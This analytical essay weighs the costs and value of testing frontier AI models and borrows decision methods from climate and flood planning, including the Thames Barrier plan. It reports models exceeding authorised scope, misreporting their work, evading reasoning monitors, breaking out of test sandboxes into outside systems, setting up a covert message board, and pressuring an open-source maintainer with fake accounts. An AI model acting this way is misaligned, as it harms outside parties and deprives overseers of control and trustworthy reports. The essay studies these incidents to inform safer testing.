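Late tests can still change a release decision, but they can also harm people not involved in them. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in the company's own tests. Two months earlier, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a safety test.

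### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. During internal testing, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

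Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failings are worse together. If an agent deletes the wrong files and reports it, the user can restore them, but if the report is false, the user may not find out until the backups are gone.

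Much less is public about the standard the model missed. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "staying in scope and authorisation". Outsiders therefore know that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, but not how much worse, or what result would have been good enough. News coverage also differed on the decision itself, which Gangwar and Kanchwala called a cancellation and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called a delay.

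Baronchelli and Barez both supported the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to release it. Barez said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and asked for enforceable rules set by governments. Baronchelli's comparison is partly fair, but nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-6.1 Astra against a published standard, as outsiders can with a car's brakes.

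### Why these tests were worth running

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were useful because a bad result was a real possibility and would change the decision. OpenAI's models had overstepped their limits that summer. OpenAI could also hold the model back without losing much, because its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

Filters nearly made biology tests unnecessary for GPT-5, but stronger filters would not have replaced the tests here. A filter screens for dangerous requests, and in this case the user's request may be harmless while the danger comes from what the model does with access to the user's accounts.

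Invented numbers, on the same scale as the earlier release example, show how much this matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model will behave badly as an agent. Releasing a badly behaved model loses 100 units. Holding back any model loses 8, less than the 30 in the earlier example because customers still have the previous model. Without a test, the developer would release the model and expect to lose 5 units. It would hold the model back only if the probability of bad behaviour were above 8%.

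Suppose the developer now has a test that catches 80% of badly behaved models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. Of 1,000 such models, 50 behave badly. The test flags 40 of those and 95 of the good ones, so an alarm raises the probability of bad behaviour to 40/135, or about 30%, and the developer holds the model back. Holding back the 135 flagged models loses 8 units each, and releasing the 10 missed ones loses 100 each, for a total of 2,080 units. Without the test the loss is 5,000, so the test is worth about 2.9 units per model. A test with the same error rates was worth only 0.2 when the developer was choosing between light and strong safeguards.

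Public pressure may also have influenced OpenAI. The Associated Press report described the decision alongside a wider push within the industry to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) noted that OpenAI had faced fierce criticism in the weeks before, after its models hacked into commercial and government websites. The tests could still have affected the decision. If the criticism made OpenAI expect a greater loss from another incident, the company would have held the model back at a lower probability of bad behaviour, so a bad test result would have been more likely to change its decision.

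### The tests on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks for a better model.

The card's overview compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version that OpenAI had released. These are the main results on behaviour, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, who blogs as thezvi:

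| What OpenAI tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment evaluations, especially of work as an agent | Similar |
| Leaving known obstacles out of reports on its work | More likely |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | More |
| Evading monitors that read its written reasoning | Better in some tests |

Testing here changed the product but did not stop the release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so it adjusted what they refuse. It also judged that both models had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the level above High, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement. It responded to those capability results with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The release of GPT-6.1 Astra had failed because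 of the model's behaviour, and OpenAI apparently lacked a safeguard it trusted enough for that problem.

The problem in the second row of the table, leaving out known obstacles, is a failure to report work accurately. That is close to one of the two problems that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently. The drop may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have given more weight to the unauthorised actions in September. But OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it held both models to the same standard.

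Safety standards can also fall over time when each model is judged against the previous one. If each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last on one measure, several releases could add up to a decline that OpenAI would not have accepted in one step. OpenAI had recognised the same danger in its biology tests of ChatGPT agent.

Mowshowitz takes a newer model's similar alignment score as a sign that developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The third row supports him, because evaluation awareness can lower a test's detection rate. In the invented example, if the test caught 50% of badly behaved models instead of 80%, its value would fall from 2.9 units to 1.5.

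### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental agents that OpenAI was using in internal cybersecurity research got around their restrictions, set up unauthorised ways to communicate and reached systems outside the test environment, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the agents breached some of OpenAI's internal systems as well as those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for developers to share AI models and data. It also reported that researchers later found the agents had built their own message board.

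The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused training of new models for two weeks, increased monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. A spokesperson said the pause and extra safety work had delayed GPT-6 Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Dealing with the damage from this one test therefore took about as long as the longest outside testing windows that developers have allowed.

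### Claude Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month, while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Axios reported that the Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

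The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Turning safeguards off helps testers bring out a model's full ability, but the version they test can then be more dangerous than the one the public will use, and they are testing it when they know least about it.

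### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

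In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (October 2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, and the police objected to the delay. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so a developer can't reserve its precautions for its most capable models. A developer also can't stop a test that it doesn't know has gone wrong, and both Anthropic and OpenAI took some time to notice what their models had done.

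### Expected harm as a cost of testing

These incidents show that a test can itself do harm. A developer should multiply that harm by its probability and subtract the result, along with the test's other downsides, from the value of the information.

A test for bad behaviour is most likely to do harm when it is most needed, because a badly behaved model is also the most likely to escape. To continue the invented example, suppose a model with live internet access and no effective containment escapes in 50% of tests if it is badly behaved and in 2% if it is not. Of 1,000 models, 25 bad ones and 19 good ones would escape. If each escape does 30 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.32 units per test, almost half of what the test is worth.

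The developer could cut the internet connection, which would prevent all this harm. But the test would then be less realistic and might catch only 50% of badly behaved models. Alternatively, the developer could keep the test realistic and contain the model well enough to stop 90% of escapes.

| Set-up | Badly behaved models caught | Value of information | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
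| Live internet, no effective containment | 80% | 2.92 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| No internet | 50% | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Realistic test, effective containment | 80% | 2.92 | 0.13 | 2.79 |

With these numbers, cutting the connection is worth slightly less than running the uncontained test, because the lost information is worth slightly more than the harm avoided. Good containment is worth up to 1.19 units per test, and a developer that runs hundreds of tests can spread the cost of building it. If an escape did 100 units of harm instead of 30, the uncontained test would do more harm than good, and the developer should cut the connection until it had a better option.

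Anthropic's suspension can be justified in the same way. It gives up some realism, which is reasonable while nobody knows how often models escape or how bad the next escape might be. Simulated tools, like those in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, may restore some of that realism. They might not work as well for hacking tests, in which the model actively looks for differences between its surroundings and a real network.

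The harm also fell on Hugging Face and the maintainer of the open-source project, neither of whom had agreed to take part in a test. A company that ignores harm to outsiders will undervalue tests that protect the public from a bad release, but it will also run dangerous tests too freely. Regulators who ask only for more testing would correct the first mistake but could make the second worse.

### Safeguards before the test

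OpenAI no longer assumes that a model can do little damage before release, which is the assumption behind testing a model first and then choosing its safeguards. In describing its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, it said the model could cause cyber harm through malicious users or through its own unauthorised actions. It said the second risk applies to internal development as well as to release, and that its safeguards must quickly detect and contain such actions.

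After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." His reason was that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Some testers therefore want outside evaluations during training. That would give earlier warning, but it would also expose unfinished models to more people and systems, making containment more urgent.

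OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides protection into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. When its staff begin to use the models, it tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely. It adds protections against misuse at release. A model therefore has some safeguards before anyone has measured how dangerous it is. The developer has to base these early safeguards on what it expects the model to be able to do, and it would be prudent to expect more than the previous model could do.

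Containment also has limits. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than its builders. Hacking tests are particularly hard to contain because they measure the skills a model would use to get out. A developer that relies on a sandbox should therefore also monitor what happens inside it and be able to shut the test down quickly. OpenAI took a week to discover the breach, which was arguably a more serious failure than the escape.

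### What the incidents revealed

The argument for running these tests is that they exposed behaviour that safer ones might never have shown. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Yet when the Institute asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so a test made up only of questions about right and wrong would have produced a reassuring result.

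The agents' message board is another example. Baronchelli's research found that testing AI agents individually does not always predict how they will behave as a group, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer that tested one agent at a time could therefore have missed the problem.

OpenAI also based a new evaluation on the breach, which measures whether a model given a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI reported that, without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This information, which the company did not have before July, is useful and may have helped make GPT-6 Astra safer.

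The result is less conclusive than it looks. Barez warned that training a model to do better on tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the underlying cause. OpenAI claimed only that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings. The next model in the series did worse at staying within its authorised scope, so a good score for one version did not guarantee a good score for its successor.

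Developers also probably did not need a real breach to learn all this. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June harmed nobody, and the cheating it found was already a warning that the model would ignore limits to reach a goal. The Institute learned some of the most useful facts about Mythos 5 from the replays, not from the original incident.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the Institute's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect their recognising the scenario rather than behaving better. The best argument for testing on the live internet is that models would find such a test harder to recognise, but it could harm people whose systems it reached.

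## How do climate and infrastructure planners decide when forecasts will not improve in time?

Flood walls and reservoirs take decades to plan and build, so engineers have to choose their size long before anyone knows what climate the structures will face. An AI developer that can't get a more informative test before a release has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Climate planners have argued for years about whether to wait for better forecasts and have developed several methods for deciding without them.

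In *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?*, Dessai, Hulme and colleagues (2009) argued that society can and must adapt effectively without accurate and precise predictions. In August 2009 the policy researcher Roger Pielke, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with a passage he quoted on his blog, which called for climate models with "highly accurate localised predictions" to guide spending on adaptation (Pielke (2009)).

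Whether a forecast will improve in time depends on where its uncertainty comes from and when the decision is due. Some uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, such as how fast the polar ice sheets will melt. Research can close these gaps, though it can also widen the range of forecasts for a time by revealing a process that nobody had included. Natural variation in the weather adds uncertainty that no model can remove. Future emissions add more, because they depend on choices that people haven't made yet. If a reservoir has to open in 2040, a forecast that becomes reliable in 2050 is no use to the engineers who design it.

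Planners use the term deep uncertainty when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or the right model. Without agreed probabilities, planners can't calculate which plan has the lowest expected loss, so they can't simply choose that one.

### Minimax regret

Planners can instead compare plans by their regret, which is the loss from a plan minus the loss from the best plan for the same scenario. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios considered is smallest.

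Suppose a coastal town has to choose a sea wall and considers two scenarios, a small rise in sea level and a large one. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with foundations wide enough to add height later. The costs are invented, in millions of pounds, and each includes construction and flood damage.

| Plan | Cost if small rise | Cost if large rise | Regret if small rise | Regret if large rise | Largest regret |
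|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 120 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Low wall, wide foundations | 15 | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

The rule selects the wide foundations, even though some other plan is cheaper in every scenario. They are a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is best in none.

The town can also check how much it matters that the probability of a large rise is unknown. If that probability is *p*, the expected cost is 10 + 110p for the low wall, 15 + 50p for the wide foundations and 50 for the high wall. The wide foundations are cheapest whenever *p* is between about 8% and 70%, so an expert who put it at 10% and another who put it at 60% could still recommend the same wall.

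Robust plans usually cost more if nothing goes wrong. Here the town pays an extra £5 million for the foundations and gets nothing for it if the sea hardly rises. If the town thinks the chance of a large rise is below 8%, the low wall has the lower expected cost.

A more serious criticism is that the result depends on which scenarios the town lists. Suppose it adds a third, in which the sea rises too fast for the town to raise the wall in time. In that scenario the low wall costs 200, the high wall 60 and the wide foundations 150. The wide foundations now have a regret of 90, while the high wall's largest regret is still 40, so the rule selects the high wall instead. Because the rule ignores likelihood, even a very unlikely scenario can determine the choice.

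### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method now called robust decision making, which relies less on a few hand-picked scenarios. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern European countries' move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could inform decisions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book on long-term policy, sets out the method with sustainable development as its example.

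An analysis has five main steps:

1. **Propose strategies.** The analysts and the people who will make the decision list the possible strategies and the main uncertainties. They also agree on what counts as failure, such as a cost above some limit.
2. **Run each strategy through many futures.** A future is one combination of assumptions, for instance 10% less rain, fast population growth and expensive imported water. A computer model calculates how each strategy would perform in hundreds or thousands of them.
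3. **Find the conditions in which a strategy fails.** An algorithm searches the results for a simple description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. It might find that a plan fails mainly when rainfall drops by more than a tenth and imports shrink as well.
4. **Revise the strategy.** The analysts add something that deals with those conditions, often a measure to take only if the conditions appear, and run the new version through the same futures.
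5. **Compare the trade-offs.** The decision-makers look at what each version costs when things go well and what it saves when they go badly.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains robust decision making, in which analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. Forecasters usually start with the most likely future and then look for the best plan for it. Robust decision making can still use probabilities at the end, when they are easier to handle because decision-makers no longer have to estimate the probability of every future. They only have to judge whether the conditions that would make the plan fail are likely enough to justify paying for protection, as the town did when it compared its own estimate with 8%.

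Simulating more futures does not fully answer the criticism about scenarios. Analysts still choose the range for each uncertainty, and a thousand runs of one model all contain that model's mistakes. The share of futures in which a plan fails is also not the probability that it will fail, because analysts choose futures to cover the plausible range, and a very unlikely drought may count as much as an ordinary dry decade.

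### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. When RAND began working with it in the 2000s, the agency served 800,000 people and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025, according to slides by Lempert. Groundwater provided 56% of its supply, imports 32%, and recycled water only 1%.

The agency's 2005 long-term plan relied heavily on expanding groundwater and recycling. RAND researchers tested how the plan would perform under climate change, partly through workshops with water managers. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents those workshops. RAND described the practical question as whether to "invest now or later" (VerdeXchange's *RAND Releases Report*).

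Lempert and his colleague David Groves ran the 2005 plan through 450 futures, using a model that simulated the region's water supply and demand month by month. They counted the plan as failing in a future if the combined cost of supplying water and of shortages exceeded $3.75 billion in present value. It failed in 120 of the 450.

Three conditions together accounted for most of these failures:

- Rainfall declined substantially.
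- Climate change reduced the supply of imported water by more than the agency expected.
- Less of the rain that did fall soaked into the groundwater basin.

The groundwater finding is useful because an average rainfall forecast would not have revealed it. The agency got more than half its water from its basin, so it needed to know how much rain reached the basin as well as how much fell.

The analysts then tried nine other strategies. The simplest change was to let the agency review the plan at intervals and invest more if its supplies began to look short. That alone removed 72% of the failures, leaving about 34. The agency only had to notice a developing shortage early enough to act, without knowing in advance which future would occur.

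Some measures were still worth taking at once, while others could wait. In one of the best strategies, the agency would speed up its water recycling and enlarge a scheme for storing water underground, then monitor the balance of supply and demand. It would pay for more efficient water use and stormwater capture only if the monitoring indicated shortages. This strategy removed more than 80% of the original failures.

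The revised strategy still failed in some futures, and analysts can't always find a better one. A similar study of a water agency in the Sierra Nevada foothills found that the eastern part of the agency's area could run short of water even with planned new supplies, in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record (Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*). More efficient water use and more storage removed some but not all of these weaknesses.

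The Inland Empire Utilities Agency didn't treat the first analysis as final. Its *2019 IEUA Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) has an attached RAND memorandum that evaluates further options for making the agency more resilient.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed a method that doesn't require a list of scenarios. His info-gap theory, which he set out in a 2001 book, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong the guess could be before a plan fails. If û is the best guess of some uncertain quantity, such as sea-level rise, and Lc is the largest acceptable loss, then:

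Robustness of action *a* = the largest *h* such that L(a,u) ≤ Lc for every *u* between û − h and û + h

The planner prefers the action with the greatest robustness. Suppose the best guess is that sea level will rise 50 cm. If one wall keeps losses acceptable for any rise up to 70 cm and another for any rise up to 90 cm, their robustness is 20 cm and 40 cm, so the planner prefers the second. The planner can also repeat the calculation with stricter or looser limits on losses to see how much a stricter limit reduces robustness.

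The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap analysis searches only near the best guess. Under deep uncertainty that guess may be very poor, so the truth could lie far from it. Suppose a modest wall gives an acceptable result for any sea-level rise from 20 cm to 80 cm. A large barrier does so for any rise from 25 cm to 200 cm, because below 25 cm it would waste money. If the best guess is 50 cm, the wall has a robustness of 30 cm and the barrier only 25 cm. Info-gap analysis therefore favours the wall, although the barrier copes with a much wider range of futures.

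Ben-Haim argues that planners have to start from a guess because nobody can say how bad the worst case might be, which leaves them without a complete range to search. This is true of some problems, but it doesn't justify a poor guess. In the example, the planners know enough about rises of up to 2 metres to include them. They could also repeat the analysis from several different guesses. If the ranking changed each time, they would know that it depended on the guess.

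The choice of method may matter less in practice than this dispute implies. In 2012, Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap theory and robust decision making to the same climate policy problem and reached similar though not identical recommendations.

### Reversible measures and safety margins

In his 2009 paper *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, the economist Stéphane Hallegatte recommended looking first for measures that would be worthwhile however the climate changes, such as repairing leaky water pipes. Beyond those, he favoured reversible measures, and safety margins wherever they are cheap.

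Restricting building on a flood plain is reversible. The city goes without the homes while the restriction lasts, but it can allow building later if the flood risk turns out to be lower than planners feared. If the city allows building now and the risk turns out to be higher than expected, it has to protect the houses or move the people. The same reasoning made it more valuable to keep an AI model on the company's own servers, where the developer could still change the safeguards.

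A safety margin is useful when a measure can't be reversed. Hallegatte's example is Copenhagen, where engineers designed new drains for 70% more run-off than at present, partly to allow for climate change. Laying a wider pipe adds little to the cost when the street is already open, but digging up the street again to replace the pipe would be very expensive. Hallegatte's advice therefore depends on how much more it would cost to add capacity later than now. When the difference is small, as with a pumping station that has room for more pumps, the city can wait.

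He also suggested shortening the life of investments, because a building designed to last 30 years needs a shorter forecast than one designed to last 100. This doesn't work for structures such as tidal barriers, which take too long to build for a short life to make sense.

### Adaptive pathways

For large structures, planners can instead divide one decision into a series of smaller ones. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) sets out a way to do this, using water management in the Rhine delta as its example.

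Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be good enough. A dyke might protect a town until the sea has risen by 60 cm. The planners know the town will need something else at that point, even if they don't know when it will come. They then use different climate scenarios to estimate the earliest and latest likely dates, which might be 2050 and 2100.

Next they draw a map of which measures could follow which. It looks like an underground railway map, with each measure as a line and each possible change from one measure to another as a station. A route through the map is called a pathway. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones, such as building houses on land the town would need for a wider dyke.

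Finally, the planners choose a first measure and the signposts to watch. A signpost is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that they should change course. It has to appear early enough for them to build the next measure before the current one fails. If a new dyke takes 15 years to plan and build, a signpost that appears 10 years before the old one fails is too late.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

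The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has kept North Sea storm surges out of the city since the early 1980s. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs it, began planning its future in 2002, and the government approved the plan in 2012. At that time, 1.25 million people lived on the flood plain, which had property worth £200 billion, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014).

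The agency expected sea level in the Thames to rise by between 20 cm and 90 cm over the century. It considered a rise of 2 metres possible, because scientists did not know how much the polar ice would contribute, but highly unlikely. It based the plan on 90 cm and tested its options against an extreme case in which the highest water levels, including storm surges, rose by 2.7 metres.

That extreme case had originally been 4.2 metres. Research by the Met Office and others lowered it, so the agency dropped the idea of a barrage, a dam that would have shut out the tide permanently. Climate research can therefore have practical value even if we accept Dessai and colleagues' argument. This research was worth paying for because it let the agency rule out a very large project without waiting for an exact forecast.

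The agency also considered building one huge defence at the start. It rejected this as expensive and environmentally damaging, and warned that the result could be a "white elephant" if the water rose more slowly than expected. It chose to maintain and improve the existing defences first, and kept four main options for later in the century:

- improving the existing barrier and walls;
- setting aside marshes to store flood water, which would let the existing barrier last longer;
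- building a new barrier further downstream;
- building or converting a barrier with locks, so that ships could pass while the gates were closed.

The agency compared improving the existing defences with building a new barrier, and found that both required the same work until 2070, so it didn't have to choose yet. It estimated that the plan would cost £3.3 billion up to 2049 and that the later works would cost £6 billion to £7 billion. The postponed choice therefore covered about two-thirds of the total cost.

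*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, gives a specific threshold as the signpost for each main step. Two of these thresholds use the water level that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, measured above the national reference level. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes to the deadlines.

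| Step | Threshold | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 1-in-1,000 water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option | None; the date depends on how long construction takes | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 1-in-1,000 water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

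The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides.

When projections change, the agency changes its deadlines but not the planned wall heights. For example, it will raise some upstream walls by 50 cm whether the deadline is 2050 or 2065. This lets the agency use forecasts without depending on them too heavily, because a forecast error affects when it acts much more than what it builds.

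### What monitoring changed

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. It checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the first full review, found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but about 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The agency adopted a higher projection, of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The recent rate was consistent with that projection, but the agency warned that it couldn't assume this would continue, because emissions or the Antarctic ice sheet might change the rate. Monitoring shows planners how much the sea has risen so far, but gives only weak evidence of how fast it will rise in 2080.

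Barrier closures were a less helpful guide. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but no more than 10 times in most years, and the agency found no statistically significant increase over time. If the signpost had been 50 closures in a single year, one unusual winter would have triggered it in 2014. An average avoids that false alarm but responds slowly to a real change, so the agency uses the projected height of spring tides to estimate when the average will reach 50.

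The agency also found that predictions of the next high tide were worth improving. Its staff use them to decide whether to close the barrier, and close it as a precaution when they are unsure. The plan assumes that by 2040 these predictions will always be within 20 cm of the actual level. If they aren't, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner. Unlike a forecast for 2100, a tide forecast can be checked within hours, so the forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

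In 2023, the agency brought forward two of its deadlines and dropped its 2012 preference for either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. Its review found that the costs and benefits of the long-term options had moved much closer together, so the agency kept them all open and promised to reassess them by 2030. If it had committed to one of its preferred options in 2012, it would have based that choice on an advantage that largely disappeared within about ten years.

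Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the area is very high (the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*). The sites it is considering for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, though the barrier itself would need less. The estimated cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 is £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012 (the agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*). Two of the reasons the agency gives for the increase, inflation and faster deterioration of the walls, would have made a single large scheme more expensive too, so the increase doesn't show that the adaptive approach was a mistake.

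The plan may have faced its hardest test in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, up to 20 years early, because they were closing it more often than expected. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site that summarised the report, said a replacement would cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. The new barrier alone would cost more than the agency's estimate for the entire plan. The agency, which had published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review earlier that month, replied that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

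If those figures are right, the agency has less time than its deadlines imply. A decision in 2040 leaves 30 years to finish a new barrier by 2070. With the same lead time, the agency would need to decide by 2030 to have a barrier working by 2060, and should have decided in 2020 to have one by 2050. The newspaper also reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency already plans to stop closing the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London by 2035, which could delay that point. It could also raise the walls sooner, but that would give it more time to choose a new barrier only if the date for replacing the current one depends on frequent closures rather than rising storm tides.

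## Which safeguards hold up across scenarios for a frontier model?

A developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is can compare its options by regret, as the coastal town did with its sea walls. The invented losses in the earlier release example give these regrets:

| Action | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Strong safeguards | 5 | 0 | 5 |
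| Hold back | 30 | 15 | 30 |

Strong safeguards are the better choice by a wide margin, and the developer can see this without estimating any probabilities. At worst, it spends 5 units on protection it didn't need. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that strong safeguards fail.

### When strong safeguards fail

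In a third scenario, the model is dangerous and attackers get past the strong safeguards. They do the same 100 units of harm as under light safeguards, and the strong safeguards add 5 units of loss, so the developer loses 105. Each cell below gives the loss, with the regret in brackets.

| Action | Safe | Dangerous, safeguards work | Dangerous, safeguards fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
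| Light safeguards | 0 (0) | 100 (85) | 100 (70) | 85 |
| Strong safeguards | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 105 (75) | 75 |
| Hold back | 30 (30) | 30 (15) | 30 (0) | 30 |

The minimax regret rule now favours holding the model back, and it would do so however unlikely the third scenario was. The sea wall example showed the same weakness. No safeguard is certain to work, so a developer that followed the rule strictly might never release anything, which is why developers also need at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

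Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous and *q* the probability that strong safeguards fail if it is. The expected loss from strong safeguards is:

5(1 − p) + 15p(1 − q) + 105pq = 5 + p(10 + 90q)

Holding back always loses 30, so strong safeguards have the lower expected loss only if p(10 + 90q) is below 25.

| Probability of danger | Holding back beats strong safeguards if the chance of failure is above |
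|---|---|
| 20% | Never |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 100% | 17% |

Two experts who put the chance of failure at 5% and 15% could therefore disagree completely about the model and still prefer strong safeguards to holding back. If there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, strong safeguards lose at most 25 units, even if they are certain to fail. Light safeguards would lose only 20 in that case, so a developer that was sure its filters were useless would do better without them.

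The developer has to estimate *q* for a dangerous model, which may be harder to guard than a safe one. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outside bug hunters to attack its new filters on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, argues that differences between the guarded models matter little because the strength of the filter largely determines how well the whole system resists attack. That argument is reasonable for filters but less reassuring for a monitor that has to catch the model itself misbehaving, since a more capable model may be better at hiding what it does.

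### Where testing should move

If the developer doubts its safeguards, it can test either the model or the safeguards. Suppose it has no idea whether its safeguards work, so *q* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it thinks the model is 90% likely to be dangerous. It holds back, because its expected loss is then 30, compared with 54.5 with strong safeguards and 90 with light ones.

If the developer learned that the safeguards worked, it would release the model with them and expect to lose 14 units. If it learned that they failed, it would still hold the model back and lose 30. The average loss is 22, so learning whether the safeguards work is worth 8 units. If the developer learned instead whether the model was dangerous, it would release a safe model with light safeguards and lose nothing, but nine times in ten it would still hold the model back. The expected loss would be 27, so learning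 whether the model is dangerous is worth only 3 units.

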